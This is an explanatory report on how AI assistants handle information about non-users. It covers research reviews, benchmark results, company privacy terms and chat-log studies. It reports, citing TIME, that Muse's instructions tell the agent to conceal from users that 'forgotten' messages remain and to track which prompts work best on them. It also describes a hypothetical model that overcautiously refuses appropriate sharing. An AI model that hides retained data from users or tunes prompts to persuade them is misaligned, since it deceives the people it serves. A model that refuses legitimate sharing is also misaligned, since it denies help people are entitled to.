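Home cameras give an idea of how companies treat people other than the user. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) examines the privacy policies of 20 brands of video doorbell and smart camera, chosen from about 100. Some of the companies acknowledged that their products record bystanders, but offered only disclaimers that leave the owner responsible for other people's data. In 2021 a British court ruled in favour of Mary Fairhurst, whose neighbour's cameras recorded images and sound from her property, with microphones that could pick up speech up to 20 metres away. A fixed camera is at least visible from the street, whereas people whose information reaches an assistant through someone else's inbox have nothing to notice, so they are even less likely than Fairhurst to complain.

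### Five ways other people become involved

The review by Chen and colleagues is the broadest account so far of how assistants built for one user come to affect others. They searched five research databases for work published between January 2022 and September 2026, screened 3,470 records, followed up citations, and kept 58 studies. From these they extracted 118 separate cases of risk, which they grouped by how the other people became involved:

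- **Shared use.** Several people use the same assistant or account. In one study of shared accounts, people left out sensitive details or deleted their history because others might read it, and private questions about a disagreement later came up in arguments between the people concerned.
- **Dealings on a user's behalf.** An assistant writes to, negotiates with or gathers information from other people or their assistants.
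- **Shared infrastructure.** People with separate accounts depend on the same memory, database or other component. In one case, two people ran the same application in separate sessions, but both relied on a temporary data store that did not distinguish between them.
- **Information about non-users.** Emails, calendars, photographs and documents in the user's accounts describe people who do not use the assistant.
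- **Sensing.** Microphones and cameras pick up people nearby.

Joanna's family could face all five risks. Ella might borrow the assistant for homework, and the assistant might message Dan about the weekend. Information about the teacher and the other 26 families' phone numbers comes in through the inbox, and a device on the table could record a visiting grandmother. The risk from shared infrastructure is the hardest for a family to detect, because it arises inside the company's systems.

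The review also shows how little research there is on families with connected accounts. Chen and colleagues assigned people to pathways 123 times. In 100 of these assignments, the people used an assistant or dealt with one directly. Sensing accounted for 15, and information about non-users for only eight. Of the 118 cases, 31 were set in organisations, six in households and families, and two in education. Chen and colleagues point out that these numbers reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often each kind of harm occurs. An email connection probably involves more non-users than any shared account, yet it has received far less attention.

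Much of the evidence is also recent. Of the 58 studies, 38 dated from 2026 and 30 were preprints. In 94 of the 118 cases, the study provided its own empirical evidence of the risk, ranging from interviews to laboratory tests. In the other 24, the support was an argument or an example. Researchers had built or tested a response in 32 cases, had only proposed one in 70, and had offered none in 16. Most measures to give bystanders some control applied to cameras and microphones, such as filtering out the voices of people other than the owner. A comparable filter for an inbox would be harder to design, because an assistant that ignored everyone except its owner could not read the school's emails.

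### Whether models notice the other people

An assistant can protect non-users only if its model detects that they are involved. Hussain and colleagues built IDP-Bench, published in June 2026, to test this. They took 493 short descriptions of sensitive information flows from an earlier test, PrivacyLens, and used a language model to rewrite them so that the information concerned several people. The material includes group chats, contact lists, calendar entries, shared locations and meeting notes. After automated checks, 97 scenarios remained.

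Each scenario is a seven-sentence story. The researchers give the model being tested the first six sentences and a vague instruction to share something, like one a busy user might give. They withhold the seventh because it states what the sharing would reveal about the other people. The model then answers nine questions, each asked in five different wordings. The researchers tested eight open models, six from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama 3.1. The largest model from each family also marked all the answers, including its own. The table gives the lowest and highest scores that any model received from either marker.

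| What the model had to identify | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| That the information belongs to several people | 4% | 98% |
| The main person it concerns | 38% | 77% |
| The other people it concerns | 54% | 80% |
| What sharing would reveal about those others | 48% | 95% |
| Whether sharing would be appropriate | 60% | 96% |

Six of the eight models scored above 90% on recognising that the information belonged to several people, while the smallest scored 4%. Naming those people was harder. The two largest Qwen models correctly judged more than 90% of the scenarios inappropriate to share, but identified the other people involved in only 61% to 73% of cases. An assistant that drafts a message for Joanna has to identify whose details to leave out, which it can't do just by recognising that something is sensitive.

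The high scores for appropriateness on IDP-Bench are weaker evidence of judgement than they look, because every scenario describes a breach and the correct answer is always that sharing would be inappropriate. A model that judged all sharing inappropriate would score 100%, even though it would also refuse to tell a babysitter about Ella's diabetes. To measure judgement, the test would also need cases where sharing is appropriate.

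Hussain and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The scenarios are synthetic, and people reviewed only a sample of them. One Qwen model helped write and mark the test and also took it, although the researchers repeated part of the work with scenarios from a different company's model. All eight models date from 2024 and are well behind those in the assistants on sale at the end of 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how Muse or Siri would do. The models also only answered questions, without searching an inbox or sending messages. The earlier PrivacyLens study found that good answers about privacy do not reliably predict how a model behaves when it carries out a task.

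### The comparison with human helpers

People have long shared information about their families with helpers and relatives. A nanny knows which child has nightmares, a secretary keeps an employer's address book, and a grandmother passes on news of a cousin's divorce without asking the cousin. Few people would call this a breach of privacy. Contextual integrity explains why, since the norms of family life and domestic work allow such information to be shared. Much of this sharing also benefits the person being discussed. For example, a babysitter needs to know about a child's diabetes to keep the child safe. It would be unworkable to let people tell an assistant only about themselves, because hardly anything in a family calendar concerns just one person.

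This is a good argument against treating every mention of a non-user as a harm. Software may even be more discreet in one respect, since a babysitter can gossip. But the comparison is with a helper who hears what the family chooses to say, remembers some of it and eventually moves on. A connected assistant can search years of messages that nobody selected for it, and may keep them after the family stops using it. Norton quotes Claire Vo, a podcast host who disconnected Instinct from her Google account and received a summary of her emails three hours later. She learned that the agent had kept its own copies. This is one user's experience, retold by a competitor, but the copies would have included emails that other people had sent her.

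A nanny also works for only one family or a few, while a company with many customers could receive the same class contact list from five different parents, and details of Ella's week from Joanna, Dan and the mother of her best friend. The company could link these records in a way no nanny could, though whether it is allowed to depends on its terms and the law. The people concerned also have less influence over what is shared. The cousin knows the grandmother and can ask her to stop, but a teacher does not know which families use an assistant or which company to write to.

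Sharing other people's information with an assistant is most like sharing it with a relative when it is done for a single task. A parent who forwards one newsletter and asks for the dates is doing much the same as a parent who reads it to a grandmother over the phone. The comparison is weakest when the assistant has permanent access to an inbox, because the parent no longer decides what to pass on about other people and the senders do not know that anything has changed.

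## What the marketing promises and what the terms allow

Once an assistant has a family's appointments and emails, the company's terms govern what else may happen to them. Companies reduce those terms to a few phrases in their advertising. According to The National (2026), Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, called Muse safe, secure and private when the company launched it, and said users control "what it can access". OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* tells ChatGPT users that "you're in control of your data" and that the company never sells it. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control".

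The terms mostly do not contradict these claims. But the claims are about outsiders, such as advertisers and data buyers, and the settings a user can change, so they leave the companies considerable freedom to use the same information themselves.

### The terms side by side

The table compares four products. The ChatGPT column draws on OpenAI's help page on consumer data, as of 2 December 2026, and its *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, as of late August. The main source for dots is Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security-advice site that quotes OpenAI's FAQ. Dots are part of ChatGPT, so OpenAI's general consumer terms fill the gaps in that column. The last column covers Google's older voice assistant, not Gemini. "Not stated" means only that the page named at the top of the column doesn't cover the point. Meta's full terms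 for Muse may be more specific than its launch announcement.

| | Muse | ChatGPT, personal plans | Dots | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Meta's launch announcement, 8 September 2026 | OpenAI's help pages, August and December 2026 | OpenAI's FAQ, quoted by Xcelcor on 3 December 2026 | Google's product page, undated |
| Training use | On unless the user opts out | On unless the user opts out | Follows the ChatGPT setting | Google uses data to improve its products and machine learning |
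| Data from connected accounts | No separate rule stated | Some sources have restrictions that can exclude their data from training | The training setting covers it | No separate rule stated |
| Advertising | Meta does not share conversations or stored data with its ad systems | OpenAI does not sell data or share conversations with advertisers | As for ChatGPT | Google does not sell personal information; use for advertising not stated |
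| Staff access | Not stated | Authorised staff and contractors, for four listed purposes | As for ChatGPT | Reviewers, including outside contractors, read the text of requests |
| Retention | Not stated | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Users cannot delete individual memories | Google does not save audio by default; users can have other activity deleted after 3, 18 or 36 months |
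| After disconnecting or deleting | Users can tell Muse to "forget"; effect on other copies not stated | Chats, files and memories remain until the user deletes each of them | Turning off memory sharing leaves what the dot already has | Other apps may keep their own records |

Muse has the firmest wording on advertising, but its announcement does not cover how long Meta keeps data or which employees may see it. A parent who has connected an inbox would most need to know those two things.

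### Muse: private from whom?

Meta's announcement supports the word "private" with two promises. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that other people's agents cannot reach, and Meta does not pass conversations or the machine's contents to its ad systems. Neither promise keeps the information from Meta itself. Meta says an encrypted version, due later in 2026, will prevent it from reading the information.

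The main gap between the marketing and the terms is the use of conversations for training. By default, Muse's settings let Meta train its AI models on people's interactions, according to *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026). Users can turn this off, including in the EU. *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes three separate decisions for users there: which accounts Muse may read, whether conversations may improve Meta's models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase. A mother who limits Muse to reading her calendar and approves every message it sends still contributes to training unless she also turns that setting off.

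It is unclear what that setting covers. Meta's announcement refers to "interactions", Axios to "queries" and GeekRadar to "conversations". Suppose Joanna, the mother in the invented family, connects her inbox, and Muse reads an email from the school secretary about Ella's test strips, then tells Joanna that the school has received Ella's supplies. That reply is plainly part of a conversation, but the secretary's email might or might not count as an interaction. OpenAI does state how its rule applies to dots.

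TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to information inside Muse. TIME read the agent's internal instructions, which users can open through Muse's file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and about people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read, whether or not those people use Muse. The pages record how people met, what interests they share and what they have argued about. Each night, the agent analyses the day's conversations. It also infers goals that the user has "not said out loud" and notes which kinds of prompt work best on that person. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings and said Muse remembers what matters, including information about others that users choose to share.

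TIME's evidence shows what Meta instructs the agent to do, but not how accurate the pages are or whether any employee reads them. An assistant has to keep notes on friends to remember their dietary restrictions. But a record of disputes and alliances goes well beyond that example, and nothing in the launch announcement would lead a user to expect it.

Some of what Muse learns also leaves the user's machine. According to TIME, the instructions describe agents on many machines teaching each other through "shared lessons", after removing names and other identifying details. Meta's spokesperson said the company uses these lessons to improve the product overall and does not pass them directly between machines. The promise that no one else's agent can reach a user's machine therefore still holds, because the lessons leave through Meta. Removing names works well for a lesson such as "short reminders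 late in the evening get more replies", but less well for one from an unusual household, and the agent has to judge for itself what might identify someone. Meta's published answers also do not make clear whether opting out of training stops the lessons.

Meta says people can tell Muse to "forget" specific things. TIME found that this does not necessarily erase the message where the user first mentioned them, and that the agent's instructions tell it not to point this out. Keeping the message is defensible, because a command to forget can reasonably apply to what the agent will use in future, and Meta offers other ways to delete message history. Telling the agent not to mention the remaining copy is much harder to justify, since a person who asks software to forget a diagnosis would probably want to know that a copy remains. However, TIME could report the instruction only because Meta lets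 users read Muse's files, which is unusual openness for a consumer product.

### Meta AI and advertising

Meta's promise about its ad systems covers Muse but not Meta AI, the chatbot inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the content and advertisements they see. Bond's *Superpowers, Not Superintelligence* (2026), an essay by a company with a competing approach, reproduces Meta's notice to users about the change. Visualping's *Meta Publishes Upcoming Update to Privacy Policy*, from a firm that tracks changes to web pages, gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees more hiking groups, products and advertisements.

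According to Visualping, people who use Meta AI can adjust their advertising preferences but cannot fully opt out, and Meta still processes their conversations. If they have linked their accounts, a chat in one app can influence advertisements in another. Meta excludes conversations about religion, health, politics and sexual orientation from ad targeting, though it may still store them or use them to improve its products. According to Meta's help page on Meta AI, the company also uses a person's age, gender and interests, including the advertisements they have looked at, to personalise the chatbot's replies. When the chatbot cannot answer a question, Meta shares the user's messages with selected partners.

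The same request can therefore have different consequences depending on which Meta assistant receives it. If a father asks Muse to find a second-hand bicycle for a seven-year-old, Meta's ad systems get nothing from the request, provided Meta keeps its promise. If he asks Meta AI, Meta may use the request to show him bicycle ads. Both assistants are available inside WhatsApp, so he could easily ask the wrong one. Fried also notes that some of Muse's privacy changes do not apply to people who use Meta AI through Meta's other apps.

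Meta plans to bring Muse to its smart glasses, which may complicate this further. Meta's disclosure for the Meta AI app, dated August 2025, covers data from the glasses' sensors and the surroundings in which people wear them. Meta decides case by case how long it needs to keep this data, and the listed purposes include improving its products and their advertising. If a person speaks to Muse through the glasses, one set of terms could apply to the conversation and another to what the sensors recorded.

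Meta can be stricter with Muse because it expects to earn money from it differently. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company will profit over time from a small fee on transactions, and subscriptions also bring in some revenue. Fried adds that people will not give their emails and health data to an agent they distrust, and that the agent is of little use without that access. These incentives make the advertising promise more believable than good intentions alone would. The transaction fee also gives Meta an interest in how much people buy through Muse, which the promise about ad systems does not address.

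### ChatGPT: how far opting out and deleting go

When the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on in a personal account, OpenAI may train on prompts, replies, images and uploaded files. It may also train on saved memories, according to OpenAI's help page on its annual summary feature, so a fact ChatGPT has stored about a child may be used in training along with the conversation it came from. OpenAI says on the same page that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to.

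Turning off the training setting works only from that point on. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations but makes no such promise about earlier ones. In its policy for Europe, OpenAI also says that it uses content to improve its models if training is enabled "or if you provide feedback", so someone who has opted out but rates an answer may still supply that content for training.

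OpenAI staff and contractors can still read the conversations of users who opt out. OpenAI allows a limited number of them to see user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support or fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve models. Opting out removes only the last of these purposes. OpenAI says it logs all access and limits it to people who need it. The press has covered contractors reading chats, for instance in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*, but the terms openly permit it.

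On the same help page, OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review or use. This is sound advice for someone typing into a chatbot, but a person who has connected an inbox cannot follow it, because clinics, schools and relatives decide what to write in the emails they send.

Connected accounts have a more complicated training rule. OpenAI applies the setting to "eligible" conversation content and says that restrictions on some apps and sources can exclude information from them. Users have to look up each source to find out whether it qualifies. When ChatGPT uses an app, it may also send that app relevant parts of the conversation, relevant memories and the user's approximate location, which the app's provider then handles under its own policy. A parent who connects a calendar so that ChatGPT can read it may not expect ChatGPT to send information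 to the calendar's provider.

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it keeps the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the user's account. The Europe policy connects the exception for de-identified content with content that users have allowed the company to use for improving its models. A parent who had training on in April and deletes a conversation in May for that reason may be too late, although the remaining copy should no longer carry the account's name.

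The user also has to find every place where the information is stored. Uploaded files go into a separate Library, and Notebookcheck points out that they stay there after the user deletes the chat. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something from ChatGPT's memory to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then check the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, Library files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The woman with the appointment at the cancer clinic might also have to delete a copy of her referral letter from the Library. If her calendar is still connected, ChatGPT can read the word "oncology" there again.

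### Dots: memories that the user cannot inspect

According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how the user likes to work. Users cannot currently see, edit or remove a dot's individual memories, according to OpenAI's FAQ as quoted by Xcelcor. If a user switches off ChatGPT's Memory setting, ChatGPT and the dot stop sharing what they learn, but the dot keeps what it already has.

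The Associated Press had described the same limit in October in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an article published by KSL that summarised OpenAI's policies. OpenAI does let people ask it to show, correct or delete their personal information, though their rights depend on where they live. Such a request is slower and less certain than a delete button, and users have to guess what to ask for because they cannot see the list.

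Suppose a woman asked ChatGPT last winter to remember that her son was seeing a psychologist. In December she creates a dot to plan a holiday. The next day she changes her mind, deletes the memory from ChatGPT and turns off sharing. The dot may still have this information, and she cannot check. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promises to keep "important decisions in your hands". A dot is designed to ask before making bookings or payments, which supports that promise. But users have much less control over a dot's memory than over memory in ordinary ChatGPT, where they can at least read and delete saved memories one by one.

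Dots also have a broader training rule than the one OpenAI describes for ordinary connected apps. According to Xcelcor, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting covers the actions a dot takes and the data it gets from connected apps. An agent that works through an inbox overnight handles far more of other people's writing than a chatbot that answers one question, so the same setting has larger consequences. The people who wrote those emails have no say in whether the user turns it off.

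Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information studies at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to someone's credit card account takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. That accurately describes the dots' memory setting, but it is a little too strong as a general rule, because companies can delete their copies and sometimes promise to.

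### How a true promise leaves room for broad use

Selling data, in the everyday sense, means giving it to someone else for money. A company that promises never to sell data can still train its own models on it, pay contractors to read it, and use it to design new products. For example, on the page for its older assistant, Google says it "never sells your audio recordings or other personal information". On the same page, it says that it uses people's data to develop its products and machine-learning technologies, and that human reviewers, some from outside companies, read the text of requests. Google separates the requests from users' accounts before the reviewers see them.

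An advertising business does not need to sell personal records. An advertiser can ask to reach parents of young children, and the company can use its own data to find those people and show them the advertisement. The advertiser pays for the audience and never sees the conversations. Meta AI's use of chats to personalise advertisements is therefore compatible with a promise not to sell data. OpenAI, which now has a help page on advertisements in ChatGPT, promises not to share conversations with advertisers. That promise limits what advertisers receive, but it does not by itself establish whether OpenAI uses a conversation to choose an advertisement.

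Some transfers to other companies also fall outside the promise as most people would read it. OpenAI's Europe policy allows it to pass personal data to a successor in a merger, reorganisation or bankruptcy, and to share de-identified information with third parties. Successor clauses are common in business and matter more for small companies. A family that signs up with a start-up like the short-lived Ollie has to consider who might own the family's records later.

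"You're in control" accurately describes the choices a company offers. Users of ChatGPT can connect and disconnect accounts, delete chats and turn off training. They cannot stop staff from reading content in an abuse investigation, take back conversations that have already gone into training, or edit a dot's memories. The phrase also leaves out the default settings. A person who never changes them is much more exposed than one who turns everything off, even though both have the same control.

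The "you" in these phrases is the account holder. Several parents' assistants may hold messages from Ella's teacher, each under a different training setting, and she controls none of them. Companies could honestly promise control to users while saying nothing to the other people whose messages are in the inbox, and in their marketing they mostly do this.

### The Stanford policy study and what has changed

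The most systematic comparison of these terms predates Muse and dots. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University analysed the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They drew up categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law and applied them to the documents that governed each company's chatbot.

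All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The training data could include uploaded files and sensitive details such as health information. Four companies appeared to include children's chats and customer data from their other products. King and colleagues found that the policies often left out essential information, so they describe many of their findings in terms of what companies "appear" to do. The study is good evidence of what the policies allow, but much weaker evidence of what the companies actually do with chats.

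Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported in September that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations unless people opt out. Anthropic adopted this approach in August 2025, shortly before the Stanford study appeared. It began asking Claude's users whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already on, and extended retention from 30 days to up to five years for those who agreed. It excluded raw content from connectors such as Google Drive unless the user copied it into the conversation, which is a clearer limit than OpenAI's reference to "eligible" content.

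Google's 2025 terms for Gemini let the company keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, even when the user had deleted them. In March 2025, as it introduced Alexa+, Amazon removed a setting that had let owners of some Echo speakers stop their voice recordings from being sent to its servers. Apple took the strictest position on training, saying when it introduced Apple Intelligence in 2024 that it did not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. It said this two years before the rebuilt Siri, which has much wider access to mail and messages.

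Advertising practices and connected accounts have changed more than the default setting for training. Meta began using Meta AI conversations for advertisements three months after the study appeared, but the following September it kept Muse's conversations out of its ad systems. In 2025, a chat log was mostly what one person had typed or uploaded. By the end of 2026, the same kind of training setting could cover an agent's work in an inbox with messages from hundreds of people.

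### Why companies choose these defaults

OpenAI says it uses people's content to make its models more accurate, safer and better at solving users' specific problems. In Europe, its legal ground for doing so is its own legitimate interests and those of wider society. Google similarly says it uses human review to assess quality and improve its assistant. These reasons have some merit. A model that misreads school newsletters will probably improve faster if its developers can see real failures than if they have to invent newsletters, and every user benefits.

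Turning training on by default also produces more data, and more representative data, than leaving it off. If only enthusiasts agreed to training, a company would learn much more about people who like technology than about a grandparent struggling to book an appointment. Developers could get some of this benefit by asking a sample of users or paying people to take part. Both options cost more and yield less, which helps explain why companies prefer to have training on by default, but doesn't show that the product needs it to be.

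OpenAI's business terms weaken the claim that training on users' content is necessary. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts, though organisations can opt in. The models evidently work well enough without that data. Employers can refuse to buy a product that trains on their documents, which gives them bargaining power that an individual parent lacks. A family that pays OpenAI $20 a month for a personal plan still has to turn training off itself.

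A few consumer terms are stricter than the norm and show what companies can offer. OpenAI's Temporary Chat creates no memories and isn't used for training, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Google's older assistant doesn't save audio recordings unless the user opts in. Its Guest Mode keeps requests out of the owner's account, which is useful when a babysitter or visiting child speaks to the device. However, Guest Mode works by cutting off the calendar and contacts, and Temporary Chat doesn't save details the user might want an assistant to remember. Muse's separation from Meta's ad systems is more valuable to a family in this respect, because it applies while the agent is connected to the inbox and working for them.

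## What people tell assistants, measured in real conversations

The importance of a company's rules on training and retention depends on what people tell its assistant. Several research teams have measured this since 2024, mostly by having an AI model label messages from ChatGPT users. Their counts cover only what people typed or pasted in, which is much less than a connected inbox would expose.

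### Early counts from public logs

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first large counts of what people tell assistants. It sampled about 5,000 English conversations, at most one from each internet address, from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. WildChat's makers had offered free access to the models in return for permission to publish the chats. The study used commercial software to detect names, addresses, account numbers and other identifiers in the sample.

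Software that detects personal identifiers found at least one in more than 70% of WildChat queries, even though WildChat's makers had already tried to remove them. One was a real passport number. GPT-4 found sensitive topics that such software misses, such as drug use or sexual preferences, in almost 15% of queries. About half of the translation requests contained an identifier, probably because people paste in whole letters and messages.

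The 70% figure probably overstates how much users revealed about real people. The software flagged a name whether it belonged to the user's sister or to a character in a story, and WildChat contains a great deal of fiction. It also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. WildChat's users were also unusual. They had agreed to have their conversations published, which may have made some of them more careful, and others may have chosen the service because it didn't require an account.

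These early collections already included other people's information. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, read ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share through a browser extension. They found that users commonly disclosed details about friends, colleagues and clients when a task involved those people. One user pasted an email exchange with a staff member about poor living conditions and asked what to do next. The study was a close reading of examples, so it does not estimate how often such disclosures occur.

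### Complete histories from donors

More recent studies avoid the problem of a known audience by asking people for conversations they have already had. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, Germany, Italy, Spain and France through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Each user had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days and received $5 for sharing them.

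The resulting collection contains about 825,000 turns from December 2022 to January 2026, each made up of one user message and ChatGPT's reply. Karnam and colleagues analyzed about 756,000 of them, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify user messages that contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. GPT-4o found such data in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations.

The rate depended heavily on the subject. Personal data appeared in 51% of conversations about health and in more than half of those about mental health. It was just as common in conversations about job applications and help with writing emails. Such tasks often require personal details. For example, a parent who wants a letter to a teacher has to explain what happened to the child. When people treated ChatGPT as a companion, more than 35% of their turns contained personal data, compared with 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser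 or assistant.

The share of donors who revealed something personal also rose, from between 60% and 70% early in the period to more than 90% by mid-2025. This measure counts anyone who disclosed at least once, so sending more messages would be enough to raise it. But donors also disclosed a wider range of things.

Zaman and Garimella (2026) did a similar study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, with donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They recruited the donors through Clickworker, another paid-work website, and collected 1,242,109 user messages in February 2026. They labelled the messages with Llama 3.3, a Meta model that researchers can run on their own computers. The model labelled 428,865 messages, or 34.5%, as containing personal information.

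A quarter of those messages concerned jobs or education, 18.7% lifestyle and habits, and 11.6% the user's mood or personality. Direct statements of age made up only 1.5%, and of gender 0.3%. About 8,000 messages were in the account credentials category, which includes passwords. The median user first disclosed something 14% of the way through their history. Disclosures then continued at a fairly even pace, with an average of 52% coming in the first half of a user's history.

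### Why the figures for family differ

Family is among the most common subjects in one of these collections and a minor subject in the other. Karnam and colleagues found information about family and friends in 12.8% of turns, just behind locations at 12.9%. They do not specify whether these are percentages of all turns or only of turns with personal data, which makes a large difference.

The second reading, that the percentages are shares of disclosing turns, is much more likely. The five most common types of personal data add up to 59.6%, but only 22% of turns contain any personal data. If the percentages referred to all turns, the average disclosing turn would have to contain 2.7 of those five types. That is implausible as an average, although a long message about a family crisis could contain that many. The table therefore treats the 12.8% as a share of disclosing turns.

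| | Karnam and colleagues | Zaman and Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| Material analysed | About 756,000 turns | 1.24 million messages |
| Share with personal data | 22% | 34.5% |
| Share of those about family | 12.8%, including friends | 3.95%, including relationships |
| Share of everything analysed | About 2.8% | About 1.4% |
| Approximate number | 21,000 turns | 17,000 messages |

On this basis, the gap shrinks from more than threefold to about twofold. Part of the original gap arose because Zaman and Garimella flagged a larger share of messages as personal, so family messages make up a smaller share of the flagged total.

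Differences in labelling probably explain much of the rest. Suppose Joanna, the mother in the invented family, types, "Ella is behind in maths and I can't afford a tutor." Karnam and colleagues report the share of turns that include each type of data, so her message could apparently count under both family and money. Zaman and Garimella told their model to choose only the closest label. If it chose education or wealth, the message would not count towards the family figure. They also told the model to assume that a question is about the user unless the user clearly indicates otherwise. If Joanna asked what to do about Ella's rash without mentioning Ella, the model would record the rash as Joanna's.

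The donors also differed. Family life accounted for 7% of flagged messages in Nigeria but 2.3% in Pakistan. Karnam and colleagues' donors lived in richer countries and had to be regular users.

Neither figure measures how often people disclose information about non-users. A message about a colleague's illness could count under health or work, and "family and friends" excludes people such as a child's teacher or a neighbour with a spare key. The share of messages with information about someone else is therefore probably higher than either study's family figure, but nobody has measured it.

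### Health in a fifth of conversations

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (September 2026), Zaman and Hoque used Llama 3.3 to search 179,057 conversations from 1,057 of the same Clickworker donors for personal health data. They found it in about a fifth of the conversations. The published figure is 21.31%, but the paper's more detailed breakdowns add up to 37,828 conversations, or 21.13%, so two digits may have been transposed.

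The definition is broad, so in about 40% of these conversations the main disclosure was the user's age, gender or occupation, given as background to a health question. In another quarter it was habits such as diet, exercise and sleep. Symptoms were the main disclosure in 16%, the names of hospitals or doctors in 8.6%, and stigmatised matters such as mental illness, sexual health or drug use in 8.1%. Zaman and Hoque rated 3.62% of all conversations, or more than 6,000, as a high or extreme privacy risk.

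Zaman and Garimella's earlier study of these donors put about 22,700 messages in its two health categories, physical and mental. Even if each message came from a different conversation, they would account for only about 11% of the conversations collected. Much of the remaining difference must come from what Zaman and Hoque chose to count, such as diets and occupations.

These results also cannot separate a parent's health from a child's. Zaman and Hoque instructed the model to assume that any symptom, drug or test result belonged to the user unless the user explicitly asked on behalf of someone else. If a father typed "temperature of 39 and won't drink" about his child, the model would probably record the fever as his own. Women's conversations contained health data more often than men's (27% against 18%), possibly because women more often ask on behalf of relatives, but this cannot be confirmed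 from the labels.

### What a model can infer after redaction

Companies and researchers often treat chat logs as safe to keep or share once they have removed identifying details. OpenAI, for example, may keep chats that users delete if it has already de-identified them. The invented family's calendar illustrated how much ordinary entries can imply, and Zaman and Garimella tested a similar idea on real conversations.

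Zaman and Garimella used software to remove names, places and other identifiers, then used Llama 3.3 to exclude any message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or origin. The name-detecting software handled only English, so some place names in other languages may have remained. Llama then predicted each donor's country, gender and age bracket from what was left of the 1,057 histories, and the researchers compared the predictions with what donors had told them.

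They scored the predictions with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines two others. Precision is the share of the model's labels for a group that are right, and recall is the share of the group that the model finds. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, the model labelled 237 donors as women and was right about 181 of them, a precision of 0.76. But 360 of the donors were women, so its recall was only 0.50. The F1 score for women, which combines the two, is 0.61. The average F1, weighted by group size, is 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

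| Group | Donors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Men | 697 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Aged 45 and over | 59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brazil | 205 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| India | 456 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
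| Pakistan | 190 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The country result is the strongest. A simpler program using word frequencies and writing style scored only 0.52 on the same task. The model was right about gender for 76% of donors, but guessing "male" every time would have been right for 66%. For age, the model barely beat the simpler program (0.51 against 0.48).

When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically did so within the first 5% of a history, or about 20 messages for the median donor. More text did not always help, as the model correctly placed 94% of the Brazilians using a quarter of each history but only 81% using the whole history.

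Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations the model gave for its predictions and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and modern interests with youth. A model's explanations don't reliably show how it reached an answer, but these fit its errors. It labelled 165 women as men and 56 men as women, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over.

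Zaman and Garimella's own totals rule out one of their claims, that the model mistook roughly a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. The model failed to correctly identify the country of 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis, but it named the United States or the United Kingdom only 113 times across all donors. It also wrongly labelled about 60 people as Indian, many of whom were probably Pakistani.

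For 212 of the Indian donors, the researchers could compare ChatGPT histories with the same person's other online records. ChatGPT histories best predicted age, education and voting preference. Google searches were better for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. A chat log is therefore about as revealing as a search history, though each predicts some traits better than the other.

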